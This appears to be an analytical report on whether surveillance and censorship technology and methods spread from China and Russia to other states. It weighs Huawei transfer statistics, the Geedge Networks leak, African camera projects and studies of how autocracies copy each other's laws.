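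Results for autocracies also vary with the statistical method. With a version of difference-in-differences, the estimates for filtering, shutdowns and arrests shrink by about a third but remain significant. The estimate for monitoring falls from 0.395 to 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero. Monitoring is the closest of the four outcomes to what AI would improve, but its estimate is the least robust.

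Huawei's contracts often include confidentiality clauses, so some countries in the comparison group probably received its equipment. By 2019 Huawei had installed safe city systems in more than 100 countries, compared with 64 in the data. Carter and Carter argue that hidden transfers make their estimates lower bounds, because they would raise repression in the comparison group and shrink the measured difference. They are right about the effect of secrecy, but a crackdown that coincides with the purchase would bias the estimates upward, and nobody knows which error is larger.

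The data also don't show what was in each project, so Carter and Carter use its price as a stand-in. Most of the money went to telecoms equipment, and the records end in 2017, before most of the facial recognition deals that Beraja and colleagues counted. A telecoms contract could lead to censorship, since Huawei's networks generally include devices for deep packet inspection, which examine internet traffic as it passes and can block it. Researchers cited by Carter and Carter found such devices in 72 countries, and found governments using them to censor in at least 18. But this evidence is about networks, and applying it to AI requires assuming that governments will treat better tools for identifying people the way they treated tools for blocking websites.

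### Courts, newspapers and civil society

Carter and Carter suggest that the same equipment does more harm in an autocracy because autocrats have stronger reasons to use it against protesters and face fewer people who can stop them.

Costa Rica, a stable democracy, was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. In 2018 its president quietly created a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other parts of the government. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings and the president closed the unit. Nothing in this account ties the unit to Huawei's equipment, so the episode shows only a democracy policing its government's use of data.

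For statistical evidence, Carter and Carter tested whether the effect within democracies depends on the strength of particular institutions. On V-Dem's rule of law index, which runs from 0 to 1, their estimate for filtering is:

effect of a transfer = 0.890 − 1.092 × rule of law

In a democracy that scores 0.5, filtering would rise by 0.34, nearly as much as in the average autocracy. At a score of 0.9, it would barely change, falling by 0.09. Monitoring would rise by 0.54 in a democracy that scores 0.5. The comparison with autocracies is rough because the figures for democracies come from a model that, unlike the one behind the main results, also includes transfers in earlier years.

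An active civil society and a free press seem to protect people in much the same way. Clean elections seem to matter less, especially for monitoring. Where institutions are weak, elected governments turn to shutdowns and monitoring more than to arrests or filtering. Carter and Carter think this is because monitoring is hard to see and shutdowns have become less taboo.

The finding of no significant effect in democracies also depends on where one draws the line between democracy and autocracy. When Carter and Carter lowered the dividing line from 0.42 to 0.33, which moved some borderline autocracies into the democratic group, the estimated effect on monitoring in democracies rose from 0.203 to 0.394 and became significant. Countries with strong courts and newspapers seem fairly safe from this effect, but those that hold elections and have little else to restrain the government may not be.

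This supports a version of the containment claim for well-protected countries, at least for sales of network equipment, but it is much less reassuring about fragile democracies.

### Foreign owners of African internet providers

A foreign state can also affect repression by owning the company that connects people to the internet. A government that wants a shutdown usually has to order internet providers to carry it out, and a foreign owner may be reluctant to comply. This makes foreign investment risky for autocrats, but few poor countries can build networks without it.

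*Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* (Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg, *Democratization*, 2025) studies authoritarian countries in Africa, using a dataset of who owns each internet provider. The more repressive a government was offline, the larger the share of foreign investment in its providers that came from other autocracies. Using a difference-in-differences design, the paper also finds that regimes could expand online repression if a foreign autocratic investor owned at least one provider. *How dictators help each other control the internet* (2025), a summary from Freyburg's university, the University of St.Gallen, stresses that majority ownership makes it much easier for the host government to monitor and censor.

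One of the two findings weakens the evidence for the other. If the harshest governments attract autocratic investors, some of the later repression would probably have happened no matter who owned the provider. The study's design accounts for this only if countries with and without such investors would otherwise have followed parallel trends, an assumption that Carter and Carter tried to avoid.

Unlike the Huawei data, the study shows an effect that doesn't depend on Chinese technology or on any technical lead, because the investors came from autocracies in general. The host government gains an owner who won't refuse it. The additional effect could be large even where other companies offer identical equipment, because a different owner might have refused. None of this requires AI at home or abroad, so the study is evidence that authoritarian states can make repression easier for one another,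 and only indirect evidence about a leader in AI.

Chinese investment seems to matter beyond telecoms. In *Chinese Overseas Foreign Direct Investment and Online Digital Freedom in Developing Countries*, Hunter, Biglaiser and Lu (2024) examined up to 112 countries from 2003 to 2019 and found that Chinese investment was associated with four kinds of limits on online freedom, while investment from the rest of the world gave different results. Total Chinese investment includes mines and factories, so network equipment alone can't explain the pattern. The pattern resembles the awkward results for Chinese finance in Carter and Carter's appendix, and leaves open whether the technology matters more than the relationship with Beijing.

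### Studies that find little effect or the opposite

Some researchers are much less worried about this trade. Gagliardone (2020) reviewed Chinese support for communications in Africa and concluded that more Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarianism or to wider adoption of a "Chinese model" of the internet. This conflicts less with the Huawei estimates than it appears to, because a government can block more websites without becoming a different kind of regime, and a shift of 18% of the gap in filtering would barely change a country's overall democracy score.

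*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on Chinese surveillance exports and protest, poses a more direct challenge. It combines trade statistics and records of surveillance projects with GDELT, the database of news events that Beraja and colleagues also used. These data provide only limited evidence that the exports reduce unrest, and the exports may even increase protest in the short term. The thesis concludes that if China were campaigning to spread repression through technology, the campaign would be ineffective.

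The apparent rise in protest may be a cause of surveillance purchases rather than a result, since governments seem to buy these systems when they are already facing unrest. The systems could also increase protest, if people resent being watched. The failure to find less protest is consistent with Carter and Carter, who found no effect of Huawei transfers on protest. Censorship and arrests can harm people even if they don't reduce protest.

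This evidence weakens the common fear that imported surveillance makes dictators safe. Inside China, facial recognition bought by the police seemed to reduce unrest, but no comparable result exists for the countries that import it. Those countries may lack the trained officers and databases that make the cameras useful. Some governments have struggled to operate the systems they bought, and Huawei has sometimes sent its own staff to help, as it did with the police in Uganda.

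Even the thesis doesn't support the strict claim that a nation's domestic use of advanced AI stays inside its borders. It attributes China's advantage in making surveillance equipment to the repression of its own citizens, and disputes only claims about why Beijing sells the equipment and how well it works abroad.

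## Leaked files and case reports from importing countries

Statistical studies can estimate how repression changes after a government buys foreign equipment, but their data include little about the equipment beyond its price and date. Leaked files can show what a seller delivered and who operates it. In September 2025 the activist group Enlace Hacktivista published 572 GiB of files from Geedge Networks, the Chinese company that supplied Pakistan's current web firewall. The files describe national filtering systems in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and others inside China.

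Files like these can show how a system works, what it can do and sometimes what its makers intended. But Geedge is only one company, and hackers and reporters look for cases that seem bad, so the files can't show how common such sales are or how much repression a typical sale causes.

### The company and its link to the Great Firewall

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known as the father of the Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge in 2018 and became its chief scientist. Its chief technology officer came from MESA Lab, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that helps develop the firewall. Wu notes in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that many of the lab's teachers and students also contributed to Geedge's code. The company is fairly small, with revenue of $18.5 million in 2021, according to Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta’s partners in digital surveillance and censorship*.

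About four-fifths of the leak is an archive of software packages. The rest includes source code, internal messages and records of work for clients. Geedge, Fang and the client governments did not answer questions from journalists, according to IJ4EU, a fund for investigative reporting in Europe.

The best evidence that the files are genuine comes from *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientists rebuilt and ran Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They found quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads traffic, and used these to identify similar deployments in the Great Firewall.

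Geedge's code matches only part of China's Great Firewall. When someone in China looks up the address of a banned website, devices on the network can inject a false answer. Researchers know of three kinds of injector, and *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Geedge's code matches one of them.

The Geedge case is more direct evidence of a spillover than the trade data. Economists had to infer from contracts and export records that Chinese police purchases helped companies sell facial recognition abroad. Here, closely related software runs in both China's domestic censorship system and the product that foreign governments bought.

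It is also evidence of commercial ambition. In January 2024 Fang spoke of promoting Chinese solutions to the world, with priority for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. But *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) found no explicit orders from the Chinese state in the leak.

### How the system filters a country's internet

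The fullest account of an installation is Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by an underground activist group that had access to the files. Geedge first tested its system in Myanmar between June and November 2022, more than a year after the military coup. By 2024 the equipment was in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet companies. It works roughly as follows:

1. A device taps the fibre-optic cable and sends the traffic to Geedge's equipment for inspection.
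2. The equipment uses deep packet inspection to identify the website or app, and blocks whatever the rules forbid.
3. Servers keep a log of the traffic for later analysis.
4. Officials at two command centres, in Yangon and the capital Naypyidaw, collect the records and set rules for all the companies at once.

Encryption hides the content of most traffic, although the system can decrypt some of it. When it can't, the system records which services people use and how they behave online. It can also link a phone's activity to the nearest mast, which gives the user's approximate location in real time.

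Much of Geedge's work went into blocking virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship by sending their traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer. During the pilot, its technicians showed Myanmar's officials how to block paid services such as NordVPN. Geedge also supplied a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal.

The files are better evidence of blocking than of arrests. Justice For Myanmar argues that the system makes it easier for the junta to find and kill its opponents, but Tong and Cai wrote in December 2025 that there was no direct evidence that it had been used to target activists. The junta made nearly 1,500 arrests between 2022 and 2024 over posts on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, but these arrests don't show that the system was used, because an informer can read public posts without special equipment.

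The junta could also get phone records without Geedge. Justice For Myanmar cites leaked documents about the Norwegian company Telenor, which gave the junta data on its customers or blocked their phones in 1,300 cases after the coup. The group links data from Telenor to the arrest and execution of two pro-democracy activists. A year before Geedge's pilot began, Telenor had announced that it would leave Myanmar.

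Frontiir, a large internet provider, denied having Geedge hardware on its premises, but Justice For Myanmar and the research group InterSecLab say the files contradict this. The owner of ATOM, another provider, would neither confirm nor deny using such filtering systems.

Myanmar's censorship also affected people in other countries before Geedge arrived, though that case did not involve AI. In February 2021, after the junta ordered a block on Twitter, the internet company Campana Mythic told other networks that some of Twitter's addresses belonged to it. Researchers think the company meant to cut off only its own users, but people in countries whose governments had not chosen the block lost access too.

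### From Xinjiang to foreign clients, and back

In 2022, Geedge began a project in Xinjiang with MESA Lab. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes tests of Cyber Narrator there, a program that maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and app use. Other features can look for unusual gatherings and send an alert when someone changes SIM cards or enters a particular area. Geedge also worked on scam detection in Jiangsu. The files contain little about its project in Fujian.

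Myanmar's contract also includes Cyber Narrator, but lists its purpose as finding the addresses of computers that help people evade censorship. The sale therefore doesn't prove that the junta maps its citizens' friendships. The junta may not need to buy anything more to start doing so, because Geedge can deliver features developed in China through software updates.

Foreign and domestic projects have developed together. Kazakhstan was already a client by the time of the work in Xinjiang, so the exports aren't simply a by-product of that work.

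Clients have considerable control over the system. Tong and Cai describe an interface through which local staff choose which VPNs to allow or block, while Geedge maintains the underlying software from China. Global Voices reports that the system relies on Geedge employees in China managing it remotely. It is unclear how far this applies to Myanmar. Justice For Myanmar believes the network linking the command centres is probably cut off from the public internet, and the contract provides for Geedge technicians to work in the country.

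Data seem to have travelled to China as well. Global Voices reports that Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab. *Geedge Cases*, a study of the leaked web addresses by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, supports part of this. They found long lists of website names in the lab's code repository, in files marked with Geedge's code for Ethiopia. The names appear to come from network taps. A list of popular websites is much less sensitive than a record of who visited them, but Ethiopians had no say in whether a foreign state laboratory received either.

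Geedge also keeps a shared database of VPN servers and similar tools that its systems have found around the world. If one client discovers a server, others can block it almost immediately. A purchase by Myanmar could therefore make censorship more effective in Kazakhstan. The statistical studies would miss this, because they generally assume that one country's purchase has no effect on repression in another.

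### Testing the leaked web addresses

Sheffey and colleagues also checked which of the domains, or website names, in the leak were blocked. They extracted 14.4 million possible domains and kept the 6,915,266 that existed when they looked them up. They tested each 25 times from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They couldn't arrange tests in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia.

298,955 of the blocked domains from the leak, or 93.7%, don't appear in either of the lists most widely used in censorship research. One of these lists, Tranco, ranks a million popular sites. The other, from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, contains sites that volunteers consider likely targets of censorship.

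This is useful to anyone who measures censorship, but the high percentage is partly a result of searching a much longer list. A better test of whether the leak reveals what Geedge's clients want to block is to compare the rates of blocking:

| Country | Blocked domains from the leak | Share of leaked domains blocked | Share of Tranco's popular sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 218,339 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
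| Pakistan | 113,796 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| Algeria | 299 | 0.004% | 0.009% |

China is the only country where a domain from the leak is more likely to be blocked than a popular website. The files are therefore a poor guide to the priorities of foreign censors. Sheffey and colleagues also caution that actual blocklists are rare in the leak because they belong to customers, and that some of the domains come from lists of popular sites that MESA Lab used for research.

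The tests also can't identify the equipment that blocked a site. Algeria is not a known client of Geedge, yet it blocks some of the same domains. In Pakistan and Myanmar, the researchers saw only that a connection ended early, which is a less reliable sign than the false answers they recorded in China. The totals don't measure political censorship, because about 24,000 of the blocked domains come from one leaked list of adult websites.

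### Pakistan after Sandvine left

Pakistan is a rare example of what happens when a supplier withdraws. Geedge quickly replaced the Canadian company Sandvine there in 2023. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall* (2025) reports that Geedge apparently used Sandvine's existing installations and added new technology. Sandvine said it wasn't aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was standard equipment with no special capability.

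Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a presentation to internet engineers, adds that Geedge kept using devices from the American company Niagara Networks to tap the cables. Sandvine could stop supporting its product but couldn't remove the hardware.

Global Voices reports that Geedge's replacement system improved Pakistan's ability to track internet traffic and to detect and block tools for evading censorship. By December 2023, its blocking list had 650,000 entries.

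Sandvine's substitute was therefore probably more capable than Sandvine itself. Staying would have had little additional effect, and leaving did little good for Pakistanis.

Geedge probably made more difference in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, where the Globe and Mail reports that it provided technology its clients hadn't had before. Myanmar also had fewer alternative suppliers, because Britain, Norway and the European Union barred their companies from supplying it with surveillance equipment.

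The United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list in February 2024, after the company had left Pakistan, and removed it that October. By then Sandvine had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on serving democracies. So sanctions can change a company's behaviour, even if a determined customer can find another seller.

### Suppliers in democracies

Geedge depends on foreign suppliers too. It managed its licences with software from the French company Thales, which let it limit how long a client had access. Amnesty International says Geedge's systems won't operate without this component. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but denied that the system needs its product to function. Both accounts could be partly true, because a program may not start without a valid licence even though the licensing software does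 none of the filtering. Geedge could presumably write or buy a replacement.

Hioe (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company ADLINK also supplied 1,708 specialised network devices in 2019 and 2020, which Geedge deployed in Kazakhstan. Much of the remaining software, including common tools for storing and searching large amounts of data, is free to download. Export controls on a single Western component would therefore be more of an inconvenience than a barrier.

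Pakistan's separate system for intercepting calls and messages uses German technology and relies much less on Chinese suppliers, so it would remain if they all left the country. Amnesty International traced shipments for it from 2014 to 2024. Since 2024, intelligence officers above a certain rank have been able to use it without a warrant.

An Associated Press investigation in September 2025 found that American companies, including IBM, had sold Chinese police and government agencies much of the technology behind their surveillance systems. Most of the companies that replied said they had complied with the law. China's surveillance industry thus grew partly out of earlier exports from a democracy, although it has since developed its own products.

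### Cameras in African cities

Geedge's files mostly concern internet traffic. The broadest recent set of case reports on AI street surveillance comes from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. In March 2026 they published a survey of Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that these countries had spent at least $2 billion on systems that include AI-enabled cameras and control centres.

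Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, and Chinese banks increasingly provided the credit. In *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*, Nyabiage identifies Nigeria as the largest market. The researchers found that governments had bought the systems for public safety but often used them against political opponents and peaceful activists, with little legal oversight.

The survey doesn't measure China's share of the African market, because it was designed to map Chinese AI surveillance. An earlier study by the same two organisations covered digital surveillance in general and found a more varied group of sellers. Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) lists companies from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Israel and China as suppliers to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. Its $1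 billion a year isn't comparable with the $2 billion spent on smart cities, because the earlier study had a wider scope.

### Uganda, Zambia and Venezuela

The best-known allegations against Chinese staff abroad concern spying on particular politicians and journalists. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, after the officials had tried for days and failed. The officials then learned of his plans for rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

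In Zambia, according to the same investigation, Huawei employees helped the government access the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who had criticised the president. Police then located and arrested the bloggers.

Huawei denied the allegations and said it had never engaged in hacking. Ugandan and Zambian officials also rejected the report. The newspaper said it had found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about the operations or that Huawei's technology had made them possible. In Uganda, the spyware came from an Israeli company, so if the report is right, the crucial Chinese contribution there was a few technicians' help with that software.

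The use of Uganda's cameras is less disputed. In November 2020, after Wine's arrest set off deadly protests, Quartz reported that the police had confirmed using Huawei's camera network to track down participants. This shows that the police used a safe city system for political purposes, but not how many of those people they could have found without it.

Reuters reported in 2018 that the Chinese company ZTE had helped Venezuela build the system behind the "fatherland card", which Venezuelans use to receive state benefits. The system's database could hold medical records, party membership and whether a person had voted. ZTE's local head confirmed that the company had sold servers for the database and was developing a payment app, but said it had no role in how the government collected or used the data.

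Amnesty International also says that CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned company, exported firewall technology to Venezuela. The first Trump administration sanctioned the company. CEIEC denied wrongdoing, but less publicly than Huawei did in Africa. Venezuela was itself under heavy American sanctions, so it may have had fewer alternatives to Chinese suppliers than Uganda or Zambia had.

### Who wanted these systems?

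Many researchers who study Africa object to accounts that treat China as the only party with a plan. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) argues that Chinese lenders and companies mostly adapted to what African governments asked for. China lent to democracies such as Ghana as well as to authoritarian states. Its communications loans were spread very unevenly across the continent, with Ethiopia receiving $3.2 billion of the $6.8 billion lent between 2000 and 2016.

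Ethiopia is also Gagliardone's best example of a government pursuing its own aims. In 2002, the US National Security Agency began training Ethiopia's intelligence services to intercept communications. Ethiopia later bought spyware from European companies and used it against opposition leaders and journalists living abroad. Chinese companies built the country's telephone network. An Ethiopian spy could therefore have used American training and European software to collect data from Chinese equipment.

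Bulelani Jili, who studies Chinese technology in Africa, similarly argues that any explanation must include local demand. Governments want to fight crime, modernise their capitals and watch their opponents, and Chinese companies offer equipment and credit for all of these. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) also notes that corruption and abuse of power on the continent long predate AI.

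This is a strong argument against the idea that Beijing imposes surveillance on reluctant governments, but a weaker one for containment. A government may want to block every VPN in the country but have nobody who knows how. Its own wishes explain why it sought foreign technology, but that technology may still determine whether it succeeds. Gagliardone himself warns that loans without political conditions strengthen governments relative to private companies and civil society, whatever China's motives.

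Gagliardone's other reason for doubt is that many African projects worked badly. He found that smart city systems were chaotic in practice, despite their reputation for sophistication. But he was writing in 2020, before Geedge started working in Ethiopia around 2021. Its contract with Myanmar includes monthly updates, training and technicians on site, which could help a government with few experts of its own. Still, in April 2024 the filter disrupted connections at Mytel, a mobile operator part-owned by Myanmar's military, and officials had to call a meeting after its technicians failed to fix the problem.

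## How governments learn repression from one another

During Geedge's pilot in Myanmar, its technicians showed officials how to block paid VPNs. That lesson came with a sale, but governments can also learn methods of control from a state that sells them nothing. Such authoritarian learning is harder to document than trade because it leaves no sales records. Most of the evidence consists of similarities between one country's laws or police tactics and another's, which can have several causes.

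### Four explanations for similar laws

Suppose that one country makes it a crime to spread false news online, and its neighbour passes a similar law two years later.

The neighbour's officials may have learned from results, having seen critics fall silent after a few arrests and concluded that the law worked. If so, we would expect them to copy what succeeded abroad and leave out what failed. The best evidence would be documents in which they compare the results.

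A government may also copy another state's methods because that state is powerful or looks modern, without checking whether the methods work. It would then tend to copy failures along with successes, and might boast of the resemblance.

The two governments may also have worked together, with one teaching the other or both starting from a shared draft. If so, there should be signs that they were in contact before anyone wrote the law, such as training courses, and the wording should be too similar to be a coincidence.

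Governments may also pass similar laws without influencing one another, which is the only case with no spillover. A pandemic or a wave of protests can push many governments in the same direction at once. If that is the cause, countries that suffered the same shock should pass similar laws even if they have little to do with each other.

Arab governments introduced anti-terrorism laws after attacks at home and after other countries in the region had set an example, according to an article by Maria Josua that GIGA's *International Diffusion and Cooperation of Authoritarian Regimes* summarises. The more obvious explanation, that the laws were a response to the global shock of 11 September 2001 and the international obligations that followed, is therefore misleading. After the Arab uprisings, fear of protest led these governments to change the laws to criminalise dissent. This combination of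 local shocks and neighbours' examples is probably common.

### Do autocracies follow their peers?

Olar (2019), in *Do they know something we don’t?*, tested statistically whether autocracies adjust their repression to what similar autocracies do. He reasons that repression is costly and its effect on dissent uncertain. A government's own experience is an incomplete guide, so it has reason to look at others. In simplified form, the idea is:

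repression = ρ × average repression among peers + domestic causes + error

The coefficient ρ measures how strongly a country follows its peers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 0.2. If the peers become 10 points more repressive on average, the country becomes 2 points more repressive. The peers also react to one another, so if an outside event initially makes every country in the group 10 points more repressive, the total increase in each country is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 12.5 points.

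Olar compared two ways of defining an autocracy's peers, one based on similar political institutions and the other on similar experience of dissent. He found that autocracies emulate and learn from regimes with similar institutions but, to his surprise, don't follow regimes with similar experience of dissent. He also found that conflict in the region has no effect on repression.

This is some evidence against the shared-shock explanation. If governments were merely reacting to similar protests, repression should move together in countries with similar protests, and it doesn't. But regimes with similar institutions can share other shocks, as when the communist governments of Eastern Europe all lost Soviet protection at about the same time. A positive ρ also doesn't show whether governments learn from their peers' results or copy their peers for prestige, since both make a country follow its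 peers.

Olar studied repression in general rather than digital surveillance. If his finding applies to AI, some governments would learn more from China's success than others. China's one-party system has close counterparts in Vietnam and Laos, but most dictatorships work differently. They might buy Chinese cameras without taking much guidance from how China governs.

### What Russia learned from Belarus

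The most detailed account of such learning concerns police tactics that needed no AI. Stephen Hall, a political scientist at the University of Bath, studied Belarus, Russia, Moldova and Ukraine by conducting interviews and tracing how decisions were made. In the *Introduction* to his book on authoritarian learning, Hall (2023) describes Belarus as a testing ground for methods that Russia later used.

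President Lukashenka of Belarus had reason to worry after Serbian protesters brought down his ally Slobodan Milošević in 2000. In 2005 the Belarusian security service compiled a dossier on the "Colour Revolutions", the protest movements that had toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine. Even so, in 2006 the authorities let 10,000 demonstrators gather in a tent city in the centre of Minsk. Clearing it took extensive force and led to more Western sanctions. When protests broke out again in 2010, the police quickly made arrests and kept crowds from gathering in the city centre. The political scientists Hall and Gel'man, whom Hall cites, argue that the Kremlin copied these practices when Russians protested in 2011 and 2012.

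The change between 2006 and 2010 is good evidence that the Belarusian government learned from its own failure. It is less certain that Moscow learned from Belarus. Hall himself argues that Russian and Belarusian officials draw on their shared Soviet past, so the two police forces could have developed similar tactics independently. Russia also faced large protests of its own and didn't need a foreign example to consider arresting people.

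Hall's interviews are better evidence of contact than of its effects. The interviewees are anonymous, and some of what they say is inference. Three argued that Belarusian diplomats must have watched the 2004 protests in Kyiv because staff from most embassies would have been there. Hall admits that mapping these networks "involves guesswork" and thinks most learning happens where no information is available. He knows of meetings among senior officials but only supposes that junior officials meet too.

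Official records are often too vague to show whether governments learned repression from one another. Hall recounts in *The Authoritarian International*, a post on his university's blog, that Nikolai Patrushev, the head of Russia's Security Council, flew to Algiers during the Arab Spring. The published account records only that he and his Algerian counterpart discussed the "prospects for the development of the situation" in the region. They may well have compared ways of stopping an uprising, but that description would also fit a conversation about oil prices or Libya.

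Still, if Hall is right, Russia learned from a much weaker neighbour, contrary to the common view that Moscow and Beijing issue instructions and smaller states obey. A government would therefore not need to dominate AI to teach others how to use it.

### The foreign agents law, step by step

Laws are easier to trace than police tactics because governments publish them. The best example is Russia's foreign agents law, whose origins lie in a democracy:

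1. The United States has a Foreign Agents Registration Act. According to one of Hall's interviewees, Russian officials copied it and made it more restrictive.
2. Russia passed its version in July 2012, during the protests against Vladimir Putin. Organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activities" had to register as foreign agents, a term with Stalinist associations.
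3. In 2019 Russia extended the law to individuals, and in 2020 to unregistered groups. It has used the law to fine and harass journalists.
4. Restrictive laws on non-governmental organisations followed in Azerbaijan (2013), Tajikistan (2014), Kazakhstan (2016), and Ukraine and China (2017). Hall thinks it "likely" that the Russian law spread to them.
5. Nicaragua adopted a law with the same name. An expert interviewed for Andrzejewski, Horigoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Innovators and Emulators*, described Nicaragua's foreign agents and cybercrime laws as "basically [a] copy-paste from Russia".

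The fourth step is the weakest. Hall relies mostly on timing here, although he criticises earlier researchers for assuming that if several autocracies do the same thing within a short time, they must have learned it from one another. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces in 2017, so Russian teaching is an unlikely explanation there.

Nicaragua's case is stronger because the name and much of the content match and an expert recognised the source, but it still rests heavily on what interviewees said. Nicaragua also signed an "information security" agreement with Russia in 2021. That agreement can't have produced the cybercrime law, which dates from 2020, although earlier talks might have.

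Identical wording is better evidence of learning than similar timing. Hall cites research by Lemon and Antonov, who found the same wording in laws on protest, civil society and political participation in Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. A shared shock can't explain matching text. The wording probably spread through a parliamentary assembly that harmonises laws across the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. If so, the five governments cooperated on a common text, and it would be wrong to credit Russia with all of it.

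The law's American origin matters for how to judge democracies. Hall argues that autocrats borrow from democracies partly to look democratic or modern. Russia could have restricted foreign funding without an American precedent, so the precedent may mainly have made the law easier to defend.

### Five countries that resemble China and Russia

Andrzejewski and colleagues at AidData, the group behind the data on Huawei projects, compared internet censorship in five countries with Chinese and Russian methods. They read reports published since 2015 by press freedom groups and the US State Department, interviewed 18 experts, and looked at V-Dem and Freedom House scores. They chose countries from different regions, and China, Russia and the West compete for influence in each country.

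| Country | Resemblance to China or Russia | Other influences and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | Turned informal censorship into law, as China did | Inspection equipment from Israeli and Canadian companies |
| Nicaragua | Cybercrime and foreign agents laws modelled on Russia's | Little technical ability, so it relies on arrests |
| Serbia | Emergency powers over information similar to Russia's | Laws mostly in line with European Union standards |
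| Turkey | Detects and blocks VPN traffic | Own telecoms industry and some borrowing from the West |
| Uganda | Vague laws and pressure against anonymity | Shuts down the internet because it lacks finer tools |

The researchers call their analysis descriptive, "not causal". They have no comparison group of countries far from Chinese and Russian influence, so they can't show how unusual these resemblances are. Vague laws against harmful speech, for instance, exist in many places.

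The interviews show that some governments pay attention to what other countries do. An expert on Uganda said that when the government sees what China does, it concludes that "we can also do it the Chinese way". The same expert linked this to foreign aid, because Chinese loans let the government avoid the conditions attached to Western aid. In such a case, it is hard to separate the influence of China's example from the influence of its money.

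Some countries learn more from neighbours than from China or Russia. Experts on Azerbaijan, for example, named Turkey as the more important model. One expert thought Turkey's government had taken its language about protecting "family values" from American conservatives. Serbia copied the least, despite heavy Chinese and Russian influence in general. An expert there called its censorship "much more plain and simple".

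### Turkey and Egypt

Two case studies from the European Center for Populism Studies look more closely at how methods spread. In *The Transnational Diffusion of Digital Authoritarianism*, Yilmaz, Mamouri and colleagues (2025) look for Turkish laws that resemble earlier foreign ones, then for contacts through which officials could have learned of the foreign laws.

China's highest court extended the crime of defamation to online posts in 2013, and China and Russia both restricted VPNs in 2017. Turkey later ordered internet companies to block 16 VPNs. In 2022 it made spreading false information about security or public order punishable by up to three years in prison. Yilmaz and colleagues see the law's vague wording as a clear sign of Chinese and Russian influence.

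That claim goes further than the evidence allows, because any government that wants broad discretion has reason to write a vague law. Turkey also had mass protests in 2013 and an attempted coup in 2016. Andrzejewski and colleagues report that Turkey's internet censorship peaked in 2017, soon after the coup attempt, and then eased slightly. This suggests that domestic shocks affected the timing at least as much as foreign examples did.

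Egypt may have learned its most important lesson about repression from its own past. In January 2011 President Mubarak's government switched off the internet during mass protests, but he still lost power. Yilmaz, Mamouri and colleagues (2025) report in *Authoritarian Diffusion in the Cyberspace* that shutdowns have since become rare in Egypt, partly because they disrupt essential services. The government now prefers to filter and monitor the internet. A 2018 law treats any social media account with more than 5,000 followers as a media outlet, which makes it subject to censorship. The law also requires internet companies to store users' data for 180 days.

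Egypt's law follows earlier Chinese and Russian ones, and Yilmaz and colleagues describe China as a central influence. But they also list Sandvine, the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, FinFisher and Nokia among Egypt's suppliers. The government may have taken its goals from foreign examples, even though some of its technology came from companies in democracies.

In their study of Turkey, Yilmaz and colleagues say that learning, emulation and cooperation overlap so much that measuring their effects separately isn't feasible. They are probably right about Turkey, but that means no one can estimate the additional effect of China's example from this case.

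### Training and visits

Direct teaching should be easier to identify, and former Soviet states do a good deal of it. According to Hall, the CIS anti-terrorism centre regularly holds exercises in which members develop tactics for dealing with protesters. Belarus and Russia take part in most of the region's organisations, while Moldova and Ukraine belong to few. Hall suggests this may help explain why would-be autocrats in Moldova and Ukraine failed to consolidate power. Other explanations include the rival political clans that Hall also describes in both countries.

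A government that wants to use a method well may need to do more than watch others from a distance. *The Authoritarian International* (2023), a Cambridge University Press post about Hall's book, argues that autocrats need to talk to other practitioners to learn the nuances, though one of Hall's interviewees joked that they can find most of what they need on Google. The post compares talking to practitioners to getting into a pool after reading about swimming.

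China has shared its experience too. In 2016 Russia hosted a forum with Fang Binxing, the father of the Great Firewall. In 2019 it passed its Sovereign Internet Law, which is based on the same idea of state control over a national internet. Andrzejewski and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which Russia learns from China, though they found only limited evidence that the two countries deliberately export a common model of censorship.

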